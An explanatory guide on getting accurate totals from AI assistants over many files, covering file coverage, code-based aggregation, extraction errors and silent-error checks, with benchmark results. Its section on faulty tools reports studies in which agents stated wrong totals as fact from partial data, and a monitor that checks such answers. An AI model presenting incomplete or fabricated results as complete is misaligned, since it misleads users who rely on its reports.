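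Guo and colleagues repeated 104 of the questions with all eight collections available at once. GPT-5.5 scored 56.7% when each collection had its own folder, about the same as when it had only the right collection, but 38.5% when all the files were in a single folder. A user who has sorted invoices by year or supplier should therefore upload them in their folders, for example in a ZIP archive.

When Guo and colleagues converted their PDFs to text, 31,300 of 764,550 pages failed, or about 4.1%. This didn't affect the scores, because they wrote questions only about pages that had converted properly, but a user's question may depend on a page that failed. At the same rate, about 20 of the 480 invoice pages would be missing, and an invoice whose second page failed could look like one the assistant had read in full.

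### Tools that keep track of the files

An agent is less likely to miss files if its tools record which ones it has dealt with. *Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) describes ScalableRAG, a system that stores named sets of documents, starting with a set that contains every file. The agent writes a search pattern, and a program tests it on every file in the set, then saves the matches and the non-matches as two new sets. The agent can combine these sets or extract a number from each file in one of them. After an extraction, the program reports how many files it scanned and how many yielded a value, which directly measures coverage.

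It also checks for signs that a pattern is too narrow. For example, it counts the rejected files that contain the main word from the question and shows excerpts from some of them. Suppose the agent searches the invoices for "Invoice date" followed by a day in 2025. The pattern would reject the German suppliers' invoices, which have "Rechnungsdatum" instead. If many of the rejected files mention 2025, the agent has reason to open a few and widen the pattern.

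In collections of more than 1,000 files or 10 megabytes, ScalableRAG can use an index to save time. If a search finds too many files to store as a set, the agent sees only a preview, and the program won't let it count or add up anything from that preview. This rule would prevent the World Cup mistake, where the systems treated partial data as complete.

Hasson and colleagues report that ScalableRAG without an index scored 71.7 out of 100 on 50 hotel pages. They also ran Koshorek and colleagues' table method with columns proposed by a model, which scored 35.5, and a search agent without stored sets, which scored 31.5. All three used GPT-4.1. When the researchers removed the stored sets but kept the search patterns, ScalableRAG's score fell to 38.4, so most of the gain came from keeping track of the files. On the full 350 pages, ScalableRAG without an index scored 56.0 and the table method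 46.6, but the margins of error overlap. The table with researcher-defined columns had scored 89.9% on those pages, though with different models and a different judge. If someone has time to define the columns, a table is probably still the better choice.

Hasson and colleagues use "exact" to mean that each set contains every file that matches its pattern. They caution that the pattern may not capture what the user meant. The method also works best when each file is one record. If a supplier sends twelve invoices in a single PDF, counting files gives the wrong number of invoices.

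### Accounting for every file

An assistant can get most of the benefit of such a system by keeping a simple list. The steps below work for a dozen files or several thousand.

1. List all the files before searching any of them. A program should do this, and it should include subfolders, ZIP archives and every sheet of each workbook. If one file holds several records, the list needs a line for each record.
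2. Try to open every file, and mark it as read, skipped or unreadable, with the reason. For PDFs, note how many pages produced text. A file with one blank page out of two is not fully read.
3. Decide which files are relevant only after reading them. If the assistant picks files by name or keyword first, it may never notice the ones it left out. Files that turn out to be irrelevant stay on the list, with the reason for excluding them.
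4. Check that the numbers add up. Every file must be in exactly one group, and the groups must add up to the number of files on the list.
5. Compare the result with what the user expects.

For the 240 invoices, the list might produce these numbers:

| Group | Files |
|---|---|
| Unreadable scans | 4 |
| Skipped | 0 |
| Read, but dated outside 2025 | 9 |
| Read, but a duplicate | 1 |
| Read and included in the total | 226 |
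| All files | 240 |

The 226 files include the credit note, which the program subtracts when it calculates the total. The assistant can also identify the four files it should ask about or mention in its reply.

If a collection is so large that reading every file is impractical, the assistant has to reject some files based on a keyword or a date in the file name. It can then check a random sample of the rejected files. If it reads n of them and finds none that belong in the total, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of the rejected files are relevant. For example, if it rejected 5,000 files and found no mistakes in a sample of 300, up to about 1% of the rejected files, or 50, could still be relevant. That may be good enough for a rough count, but whether it is good enough for a sum depends on how large the amounts in those 50 files could be.

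Comparing the list of files with what the user expects can catch mistakes that checking the files alone would miss. If the user mentions 240 invoices and the assistant's list has only 200, the upload may have failed partway. If the user hasn't given a number, the assistant can ask roughly how many there should be, or state how many it found. It can also compare smaller groups. For example, if a hosting company bills every month, there should be twelve invoices from it for 2025. If there are only eleven, the user probably forgot to attach one, and the total will be too low even though the assistant read every file it received.

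## Passing the calculation to code or a database

Once the assistant has a complete list of files, it must still take the right amount from each one and add them up. A computer adds without mistakes, but the evidence only partly supports the usual advice to use a tool. On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored up to 22 points higher with tools than by reading, while an agent with a different set of tools scored 16 to 18 points lower. The outcome depends mostly on whether the program can reach every record, and on whether a model or a simple text pattern interprets each one.

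### Three ways to use a program

The assistant can write a script to search the files. For the invoices, it would open a few to see their layout, write a program that looks for words like "Amount due" followed by a number, and run it on all 240. Then it would look at the invoices where the program found nothing, add more patterns and run it again. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on tasks of this kind. They gave it a question and the location of a text file, and let it decide how to proceed. One question was which user had the most contradictions among 1,772 pairs of sentences. Codex wrote a program that looked for words like "no", "not" and "never", checked the results and added phrases such as "only one". This method is quick but crude, because it could count "She attended every meeting" and "She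 never missed a meeting" as a contradiction just because the second sentence contains "never".

Another method is to extract the data into a table and then query it, as Koshorek and colleagues did with the hotel pages. TallyMem, the system in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, turns the log of an AI agent's actions into a table with one row per step. When a question arrives, a model writes a short specification of which steps to consider, what conditions they must meet and what to do with them, such as count or group them. A program then applies it to every row. In one log of 150 steps, Qwen3-32B miscounted five of eight types of action when it read the log, but got all eight right when it had the query result.

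To avoid false zeros, TallyMem also discards a query if a search term appears nowhere in its column or no row meets the conditions. The same rule would help with invoices. If the table lists "Mueller GmbH" but the query searches for "Müller GmbH", the database will return nothing, and without the rule the assistant might report that the company spent €0 with that supplier.

A program can also send each record to a model separately and combine the replies. For the 240 invoices, it would work like this:

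1. The program goes through the list of files and opens one invoice at a time.
2. It sends the text to a model with a fixed instruction, such as to return the supplier, invoice number, date, currency and amount due.
3. The model sees only that invoice and returns one row.
4. The program collects the 240 rows, removes duplicates, converts the dollar amounts and adds everything up.

Each call gives the model a short text with one record, which is what models handle best. The calls needn't cost much more than reading all the invoices at once, because the model still processes each page only once.

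*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a general version of this method. The system stores the user's entire text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length and opening. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, split it up and call a model on any of the pieces. The results stay in variables, and the model sees only a shortened version of anything the code prints, so its context window doesn't fill up. The process ends when the code stores an answer in a variable called Final.

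In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, the program starts a full agent for each record or group of records, instead of making a simple model call. Each agent has its own context window, can open files and run code, and writes its result to a shared file. The main program then combines the results. Agents can start further agents, by default up to three levels deep.

Users rarely split up the work themselves, so the assistant has to do it without being asked. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a system could solve OOLONG-synth by labelling each text separately and adding up the labels, but they kept the questions whole because people tend to give an assistant the entire task at once.

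### How GPT-5 scored with each method

Cao and colleagues compared several methods on 200 OOLONG-synth questions, with texts averaging more than half a million tokens. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* later added its own method to the comparison, using 199 questions and the same model. The last row uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead.

| Method | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a search tool | 31.4 | $0.09 |
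| Retrieve the top 10 passages | 45.5 | $0.05 |
| Full text | 59.2 | $1.42 |
| Recursive model calls | 64.4 | $0.92 |
| Coding agent | 71.8 | $0.19 |
| Recursive agents | 81.4 | not measured |
| Recursive agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 | not measured |

The coding agent scored 12.5 points higher than reading the full text. It also cost about a seventh as much, because most of the text never went through the model. The comparison is a little unfair to reading. Many of the texts were too long for GPT-5, so Cao and colleagues gave it up to 200,000 tokens at a time, with 50,000 tokens of overlap, and had it combine the partial answers. GPT-5 could easily count any record in an overlap twice.

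The recursive agents gained another 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 14.8). The paper attributes this to the coding agent relying on text patterns, while the recursive agents had a model interpret each entry. That is plausible, but the researchers took the other scores from Cao and colleagues rather than rerunning those methods. We also can't tell how much of the 89.8 score is due to Claude Sonnet 4.5, because neither paper tested it on these questions with the other methods.

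The score on numerical answers is more relevant to someone who wants a total, and it was lower. With GPT-5, the recursive agents scored 69.3 on these, compared with 87 to 89 on questions about users, labels and comparisons. OOLONG gives partial credit for near misses, so at most 69% of the numbers were exactly right. The paper attributes the lower score to the penalty for near misses, but a near miss is still wrong for a user who needs the exact number.

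GPT-5's recursive agents still did worse on longer texts. They scored between 87 and 100 on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and between 53 and 80 above that length. These figures are rough because there were only about 15 questions at each length. Pham and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6-sol showed that tools also help newer models.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that code alone isn't enough when each record needs interpretation. On 50 OOLONG questions with texts of 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44 by reading. It scored 36 when it could write code but not call other models, and 56 when its code could call the smaller GPT-5 mini. With only 50 questions, each score could be off by about 14 points, so the drop from 44 to 36 may be due to chance. The average cost rose from $0.14 for reading to $0.43 with calls to GPT-5 mini.

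On questions that require comparing every record with every other, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by reading the texts, even though they had only 32,000 tokens. It scored 58 with one level of model calls and 76 with three levels. Finding duplicate invoices requires the same kind of comparison if the invoice numbers are missing or unreliable, and 240 invoices form 28,680 pairs. If the numbers are reliable, a program can find the duplicates by sorting the invoices by number.

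TallyMem's results show a similar benefit from queries. Of 776 questions about the histories of software projects, Qwen3-32B answered 39.2% exactly right by reading as much of the history as possible, and 49.0% with TallyMem. The most common remaining error was a specification that selected the wrong events. The program then counted those events correctly, so the user can't tell from the number alone that it is wrong.

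### When search and code did worse than reading

Bertsch and colleagues also tested GPT-5 as an agent that could search the *Critical Role* transcripts for individual lines of dialogue and run code, for up to five steps. The agent scored 16.15 points lower on one episode than GPT-5 did by reading the transcript, and 17.67 points lower on two.

Codex's program could use the whole file, but Bertsch and colleagues' agent had to find lines through a search tool, and its code could only work on what the search returned. A player can report a dice roll by saying "seventeen, with the bonus", which uses none of the words in the question, so five searches are unlikely to find every such line in a four-hour episode. In Cao and colleagues' tests, both methods that depended on search also scored below reading, on both the transcripts and OOLONG-synth.

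The agent was also compared with a stronger baseline, because GPT-5 can still read one or two episodes fairly well. Cao and colleagues' transcripts averaged 385,000 tokens, or about seven episodes, and reading them gave a score of only 22.5. Codex did better but still poorly, at 33.7, partly because a conversation doesn't divide into records as neatly as a stack of invoices does.

Adding a search tool to Codex didn't help either. Its score on the transcripts fell slightly, to between 30.9 and 32.4. On another benchmark, with 100,000 web documents, Codex ran about 15 searches of its own per question without the search tool and 8 to 10 with it. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents come to depend on the tool and explore the files less.

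When a product puts PDFs in a search index, the assistant's code may be able to open only the excerpts that the search returned. It will then get the wrong yearly total even though it adds the figures correctly. The assistant should check that its code can open the original files before relying on it.

### Extracting the right figures

All three methods depend on getting the right figure out of each document. Four accounting and finance researchers tested this on 5,000 annual reports that US-listed companies filed between 2014 and 2023, as Lugo (2026), in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, reports. They gave a model the reports as plain text, as web pages (HTML) or in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard label to each figure. One of the four, Markelevich (2025), explains that they asked for 26 figures, some from the main financial statements and some from the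 notes. These were the error rates:

| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All figures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Figures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Wrong scale, such as thousands read as millions | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

Most of the overall improvement came from fewer scale errors. A normal report may say "in thousands" only once, at the top of a table, but XBRL gives every amount in full dollars. Without the scale errors, the error rates would be about 10% for plain text and HTML and 9% for XBRL. An assistant that works from PDFs can get some of the same benefit by recording the unit next to each amount and converting everything to one unit before adding. Labels also seem to help in other ways with figures from the notes, where errors fell by about three-quarters.

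Invented figures were uncommon, at under 2% when the model had the filing. More often, the model took a real number from the wrong line or gave it at the wrong scale. It made more errors with larger companies, which is bad for sums because those companies' figures add the most to the total. When the team repeated the analysis, a newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, particularly with HTML.

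Even an error rate of 9.19% is too high for a total across many reports. If errors are independent, the chance of correctly extracting one figure from each of 20 reports is about 15% with XBRL and 2% with plain text. Markelevich wrote for the website of XBRL US, which promotes the format, but it is unsurprising that labelled data is easier to extract. If a supplier's portal or the company's accounting software can export the invoices as a spreadsheet, the assistant should ask for that before reading the PDFs.

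### Deciding when to run a program

Running a program can be less accurate than reading when there is little data to combine. Wang and colleagues compared fixed strategies using three older models. On mostly short tables, the models averaged 75.2% by reading and 64.6% by running a program. On longer tables, they averaged 41.0% by reading and 59.5% with a program. In TallyMem, adding the computed result raised accuracy by 16 to 33 points on questions that combined many events, but on questions about a few events the effect ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 5. A badly specified query can mislead a model that would otherwise have read the answer correctly.

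Wang and colleagues' system, TableRoute, therefore chooses a method by the size of the table and the type of question:

- If the table and the question don't fit in the context window together, it runs a program.
- If they fit and the table is no larger than a set limit, the model reads the whole table.
- If they fit but the table is above the limit, the system first cuts the table down to the relevant rows and columns, and the model reads what is left.

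When the question needs a sum, count or average that a program can calculate reliably, the system also gives the model the result.

These limits are lower for aggregation than for lookups. To set them, the researchers subtracted 10 points from each model's accuracy on small tables to get a target. They then sorted the test questions by table size, split them into groups of at least 50, and checked whether they could be confident that each group's accuracy was above the target. The limit is the table size at which a group first fails this check.

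For this check, they use a lower confidence bound, L. If the model answered k of n questions correctly, L is the accuracy at which a model would get k or more right only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from k to n

GPT-4o mini was right on 79.6% of the small tables, so its target was 69.6%. If it answered 40 of 50 questions correctly in a group of larger tables, its accuracy would be 80%, but L would be only 68.4%, below the target, so the group would fail. With 41 correct, L would be about 70.7% and the group would pass. With 400 correct out of 500, the accuracy would again be 80%, but L would be about 77%, because chance has less effect on a larger sample.

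The 10-point tolerance may suit a general question-answering system, but it is far too loose for a tax return. Someone who needs exact totals can use the same procedure with a stricter target, which would send more questions to a program.

Models weren't very good at choosing a method. On the long tables, GPT-4o mini was right 60.4% of the time when it picked the method, compared with 58.1% when it always read the table. A perfect choice would have given 69.1%. No real system could be expected to reach that figure, because it counts a question as correct if any method happened to get it right. On a collection of mostly very large tables, letting the model choose gave 66.8%, compared with 69.7% for always running a program. Trying several methods and having the model pick the best answer gave 62.0% on the long tables, but used about four times as many tokens as reading the table.

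The newer GPT-5 mini chose about as well as the fixed rule. On the long tables, it scored 68.8% when a model picked the method and 69.6% with TableRoute's limits. A perfect choice would have given 76.2%. Whether to trust the model's choice may therefore matter less than it did, but there is still room for improvement.

Agents that work with files often turn to code without being told. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Codex wrote much more code for OOLONG questions than for other kinds. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* attributes some lost points to the main agent answering directly instead of starting other agents, mostly on longer texts. But it reports that every test run produced a script, so it's unclear how often the main agent answered directly.

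Keeping the files out of the prompt may help, because the model then can't answer directly from the text in front of it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the coding agent OpenCode scored 32 with GPT-5 when the text was in the prompt and 52 when it was in a file. With Qwen3-Coder, though, the score fell from 36 to 24. Until there is better evidence, it seems safest for the assistant to run a program when the answer depends on more than about 15 or 20 records. Users can also ask it to do so.

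### Getting the same answer again

A saved program gives the same total every time it runs on the same files. If the assistant is asked the same question again, it may write a new program based on different choices and get a different total. An article from XBRL International, the organization behind the XBRL format, describes getting five different results from the same question about company filings. The question was where revenue had increased, but the filings contained several kinds of revenue, and the model picked one each time. This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often answers vary this way.

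The invoice question could have the same problem. Suppose the assistant includes value-added tax in 70% of runs, leaves it out in the other 30%, and does everything else correctly. Two runs will then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The disagreement comes entirely from how the assistant interprets "spent", so better arithmetic won't fix it.

The assistant should settle such choices before it writes the program and record them with the result. If the user adds three late invoices next month, it should run the same program again, because a new one may change the total for reasons unrelated to those invoices. Comparing totals from two runs over the same files can reveal that something is undefined if the totals differ, but it can't detect an error that both runs share, such as skipping the same scans.

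### What Microsoft advised for Excel

The COPILOT function, which Microsoft has since decided to drop, let people in Excel's preview programs call an AI model from a spreadsheet cell. Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* reports that the formula =COPILOT("sum the numbers above") returned 15, and the testers couldn't work out why. Adding the word "all" produced a very different number.

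Microsoft's help page advised against using the function for numerical calculations. Microsoft recommended ordinary formulas such as SUM and AVERAGE for anything that has to be accurate or reproducible, and XLOOKUP for finding values. It also warned that the function might return a different result whenever Excel recalculated the sheet, and advised against using it for financial reporting. It did recommend the function for summarizing and categorizing text.

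A model can label each record and leave the counting to a formula. For example, to count complaints in a column of customer comments, the model can label each comment in the next column, and COUNTIF can count the labels. The user can check the labels and correct any that are wrong, and the count updates automatically.

Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) announced in August that Excel's COPILOT function would end on September 14 and directed people to the Copilot side pane. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave no technical reason, and objects that a chat pane can't replace a function, because a formula stays in the workbook, recalculates when the data changes and is visible to anyone who opens the file. For the same reasons, it may be better to ask a chat assistant for a formula instead of a number.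 If it replies with =SUM(F2:F227), the user can see which rows the total includes.

### When no tool is available

Sometimes the assistant can't run code, perhaps because a company has turned the feature off. It should first say so, since the user may only need to change a setting. It can still write a program or formula for the user to run. For example, someone with a spreadsheet of payments needs only a SUMIFS formula and instructions on where to paste it.

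The assistant can read PDFs a few at a time and turn them into rows. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* suggests how large a batch might be. In a test where the whole log was visible, the model counted correctly for every log with 14 events, but for only 80% of logs with 53. A batch of 12 invoices would be smaller than the 14-event logs, and 20 batches would cover all 240 invoices. It is best to start a new conversation for each batch so that earlier invoices don't lengthen the text.

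For each invoice, the assistant should write the file name, invoice number, date, currency and amount, without giving a total. It takes some patience, but the user can then paste the rows from all 20 batches into one spreadsheet, which can remove duplicates and add up the amounts so the model doesn't have to.

Developers may eventually be able to build some kinds of counting into the model. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, attach a small counter that records the identity of each item as the model reads the text. Repeated items don't change it, and counters from separate batches can be merged without counting anything twice. With a million records, its estimate of the number of different items was off by 1.6% on average, and it used only two kilobytes of memory. It could estimate how many suppliers a large company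 has, but not the total of their invoices. For a few hundred suppliers, a spreadsheet can remove the duplicates and give the exact count.

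## Checking a computed number for hidden errors

A saved program gives the same total every time, even when that total is wrong. A computer reports an error when it can't carry out an instruction, for example because a file is missing or a column contains text instead of numbers. An instruction that runs but is wrong for the question produces no error message, so the user gets a silent error, a wrong result that looks like a correct one.

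Suppose an assistant has put a few documents into a table, and the user asks for the total in euros:

| Document | Amount in the table | Amount that should count |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice A | 1,200.00 | 1,200.00 |
| Invoice B | 950.00 | 950.00 |
| Invoice B, second copy | 950.00 | 0.00 |
| Credit note, printed without a minus sign | 300.00 | −300.00 |
| Invoice C, in thousands of euros | 4.10 | 4,100.00 |
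| Total | 3,404.10 | 5,950.00 |

The SUM formula adds the values correctly and returns €3,404.10. The second copy makes the total €950 too high. The credit note makes it €600 too high, because the formula adds €300 instead of subtracting it. Invoice C makes it €4,095.90 too low. These errors partly cancel, leaving the total €2,545.90 too low. Correcting only some of them can increase the overall error. If the assistant removes the duplicate and fixes the sign but overlooks the thousands error in Invoice C, the total becomes €1,854.10, which is further from the correct total of €5,950.

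### How often this happens

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. One question was about the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. The model tried each question three times. Given only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, it wrote 90 programs, of which 71 ran. Of those 71, 46 (65%) gave a wrong answer, and 39 of those 46 had selected the wrong part of the data.

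Describing the dataset's categories, codes and units to the model reduced wrong answers to 33% of the programs that ran. Allowing up to three attempts reduced this share further, to between 21% and 23%. Showing the model what had gone wrong in a failed attempt, rather than just repeating the request, made no difference to the number of correct answers. An error message can help a model repair its code, but it rarely shows that the program used the wrong category. It should therefore help to tell the model what each column in the invoices means, such as whether "amount" includes tax, before it writes a query.

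In *Fail Loudly* (2026), Yan, Deng and colleagues audited DS-STAR, a data analysis agent that checks its own plans and results in several rounds. They ran it on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks and examined the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of these, or 70%, the agent had delivered a normal-looking result that was wrong. It delivered nothing on 84 tasks. About 42% of the results it delivered were therefore silent errors, and that figure excludes partly wrong results that earned some credit. One task was to show two top-five rankings side by side. The agent instead paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows.

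The Data Agent Benchmark gives a better idea of where the mistakes come from. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, wrote 104 questions about 17 datasets, spread the data over several databases and made it messy on purpose. The same contract amount might appear as 1500000, as 1.5M or as "one million five hundred thousand dollars". The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly on the first try. Two models then classified the wrong answers by cause:

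| Cause of the wrong answer | According to GPT-5 | According to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan, faulty program | 57% | 44% |
| Plan that could not give the right answer | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong table or column | 11% | 13% |

The exact shares are uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 30 runs, the researcher's labels fully matched GPT-5's in only 20. But both models' labels showed that agents usually pick the right data and then go wrong in planning or carrying out the calculation. These mistakes can occur without an error message. One program searched for the word MALE and also found it inside FEMALE. Another took part of a book's ISBN for its year of publication. One bad plan averaged the books' average ratings instead of averaging all the reviews, which is the same mistake as averaging the averages of invoice batches.

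### When a tool returns wrong data

A correct program will also give a wrong total if it receives incomplete data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this by disrupting the tools of four agents. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a file. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the right answer was 48,750.

Agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38% of the runs in which a tool was set to return partial data. This figure probably understates the danger, because the fault left the data unchanged in more than a quarter of the runs where it occurred. When the system refused access to a file, agents gave a wrong answer in only 15% of runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 78%. Partial data is harder to notice than a refusal because an incomplete table looks much like a complete one.

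Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which combined a stronger model that watched the agent with a program that checked the agent's final answer. The program tested whether the numbers in the answer appeared in the tools' output, and it also recalculated any sums, averages and counts. With the monitor, the share of runs ending in a false answer fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and the share ending in a correct one rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version had only asked a model whether the answer was made up. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

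To catch the revenue error, the agent needed a row count that did not depend on the faulty read, such as the number of lines in the original file. Repeating the calculation would not have caught it, since 32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent had. For invoices, the list of uploaded files can provide the independent count.

Telling an agent to be careful doesn't seem to help much. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The models reacted to a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so the wrong value accounts for only about 32 of those 58.8 points. Instructing the models to check every result did not improve detection.

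*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, by inserting plausible wrong values into online retail workflows and having the models continue from there. The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the value was right and 28% to 40% when it was wrong. They noticed the error and tried to address it in only 21% to 34% of runs. When the researchers made three of the models stop and consider whether each tool result was trustworthy, the models noticed more errors, but their final answers improved only slightly.

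Requesting the data again was more promising. Among runs where a model noticed the problem, 66% succeeded if it called the original tool again and 39% if it didn't. But this test planted the wrong value only once, so a new request could return the right one. If a spreadsheet contains a wrong amount, reading it again will return the same amount, and the assistant needs a second source, such as the original invoice. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, also found that agents failed mostly because they confidently used incorrect tool results. The best of their five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77.

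### How the RADAR runtime checks each step

Yan and colleagues designed the RADAR runtime, a system that sits between an agent and its data, to catch some of these errors before they spread. It records what the agent has seen of each file and whether that was the whole file. The agent has to submit each operation in a fixed form that names the data it uses. Before running a database query, the system compares the query with its records.

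For example, suppose an agent wants all the rows where the country is "United States", but the table uses "USA". As in the search for "Müller GmbH", the result could be a false zero. If the system has a complete list of the values in that column, and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the query and shows the agent the list. If it has only a preview, it lets the query run, because "United States" could still appear further down.

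If 12 of the 240 invoices are in dollars, a random preview of 20 will contain none of them about a third of the time. The first 20 rows can be even more misleading, since people often sort tables by supplier or date.

To decide whether a list is complete, the system counts the different values in the whole column, ignoring blanks. Let d be that number, L the list it has retrieved, and τ the most values it is willing to list. The list is complete if

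0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here |L| is the length of the list and |set(L)| is the number of distinct values in it. The condition means the list has no repeats and leaves nothing out.

Other checks reject columns that don't exist and require an explicit rule for matching rows when a query combines two tables. The second check stops the 25-row ranking. If a filter or a join returns no rows, the system shows the agent the values involved but doesn't reject the result, because zero may be the right answer.

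On the same 1,054 tasks and with the same underlying model, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and the RADAR runtime made 289. DS-STAR gave no result on 84 tasks, compared with 24 for RADAR. Removing RADAR's checks and their feedback raised its silent errors to 377. Keeping the checks but removing its careful first look at the files raised them to 409, so that first look mattered at least as much as checking the queries.

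The RADAR runtime reduced mistakes in transforming data, such as bad joins, from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but it reduced mistakes in choosing which data to use only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a join has no matching rule, but it can't determine whether "spent" means invoices received or payments made. Even with the runtime, 28% of delivered results were silent errors.

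A second model can also check the work, but it needs access to the data. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to score each step of another model's reasoning. Using these scores to choose among several attempts worked no better than taking the most common answer, partly because the models gave good scores to steps that ran successfully but produced wrong results. The researchers then trained a small model that could run its own code on the data, and it outperformed much larger checkers.

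### Finding an error and fixing it

Once a check has found a suspicious value, the assistant has to decide what to do with it. The RADAR-T tables, which have nothing to do with the RADAR runtime, contain planted errors such as missing values, inconsistent formats and entries that contradict each other. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, asked three models 154 questions about such tables. The models saw each table in its original form, with the relevant errors marked, or with those errors already repaired. To repair a table, people corrected a value if the rest of the table showed what it should be, and otherwise removed the row. These were the shares of correct answers when the models could run code:

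| Model | Original | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Giving the models repaired tables added another 39 to 59 points. The models could calculate well enough, but they often failed to correct bad values or to judge when to leave out a row. They still needed code, because without it they answered only 29% to 68% of the questions correctly from the repaired tables.

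In the five-row example, 4.10 could be the price of a coffee, or it could mean €4,100. A warning that the number looks too small doesn't resolve this, so the assistant has to go back to the invoice and find the note that says "in thousands", or ask the user.

The order of the rows also affected which errors the models found. In tests with 60 of the questions, the researchers moved the faulty rows without changing any values. When the models read the tables without code, they were 12 to 17 points more likely to find every relevant faulty row if those rows were near the end rather than the beginning. They were 8 to 16 points less likely to do so if the rows were far apart rather than close together. Both effects were smaller and mostly uncertain when the models could run code.

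One remedy is to have a model inspect several shuffled copies of the table. With five shuffled copies, Qwen Plus found every relevant faulty row in 79% of tables, compared with 59% when it inspected the original order five times. Giving a code agent detailed instructions to check these findings and act on them raised the share of correct answers by 4 to 19 points across five models, though the smallest gain could be chance. The inspections also produced many false alarms, with Qwen Plus flagging rows in 10 of 13 tables that had no errors affecting the answer. The assistant should therefore verify each suspicion before changing anything. If it can state a rule exactly, such as "no amount may be blank", a program can test every row, and the order makes no difference.

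### Errors that carry over in a long conversation

People often follow up on a total with requests like "leave out the travel invoices" or "go back to the version from before". *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 long analyses with an average of 33 requests each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48%. Accuracy fell by almost 47 points between the first and last tenth of an analysis.

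Between 52% and 69% of the mistakes, depending on the model, were related to session length. Most often, a step was correct but used a wrong result from earlier. The models also took fewer steps per request as the session went on, which may mean they checked less. Clearing all stored results partway through helped a little when the analysis had been going badly, but did a lot of harm when it had been going well.

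For a number that matters, it seems best to write down the current rules at the end of the conversation and rerun the whole calculation from the original files. If the new total differs from the one in the conversation, an earlier filter or correction may still be in effect.

### A checklist for totals

Joins need particular attention because they can add or lose rows without warning. A join combines two tables by matching a column they share, such as the invoice number. Suppose a €1,000 invoice was paid in two instalments. If the assistant joins the invoices to the payments, that invoice appears twice, once for each payment, and adds €2,000 to the invoice total instead of €1,000. *Grain Theory* (2026) calls this a fan trap and recommends summarizing first, in this case by adding up the payments for each invoice before joining the tables.

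A join can also drop rows. If an invoice is dated on a Saturday and the table of exchange rates covers only working days, a join that keeps only matches will leave that invoice out. If one invoice disappears and another appears twice, the number of rows stays the same. The assistant should therefore count both the rows and the distinct invoices.

These checks cover the most common problems:

1. Record counts. Count the rows and the different invoices before and after each join or filter, and explain any change. If 226 invoices belong in the total, all 226 should still be there at the end. Matches can fail because of stray spaces or because a spreadsheet has turned customer number 00421 into 421, as *Pandas for Reproducible Data Analysis* (2026) points out. It also describes a setting in pandas, a Python library for working with tables, that stops a join if a lookup table lists the same key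 twice.
2. Duplicates. Look for rows with the same supplier and invoice number. If the copies agree, keep one. If they don't, someone has to find out which is right. *TrustDABench* (2026) gives the example of a ledger that listed one product twice, with 43 units and with 25. Claude Sonnet 5 added both and reported a total of 1,176, when the right answer was 1,151 or 1,133.
3. Signs. List all the credit notes and refunds, and make sure each one lowers the total. Some suppliers print a minus sign and others don't, so reversing every sign would create new errors. It is safer to remove any minus signs first and then subtract the amounts.
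4. Units. Check that every amount is in the same unit. Comparing each amount with others from the same supplier can reveal one that is a thousand times too small.
5. Currencies. List every currency in the table, including blanks, and calculate a subtotal for each before converting. Note which exchange rate was used and for what date.
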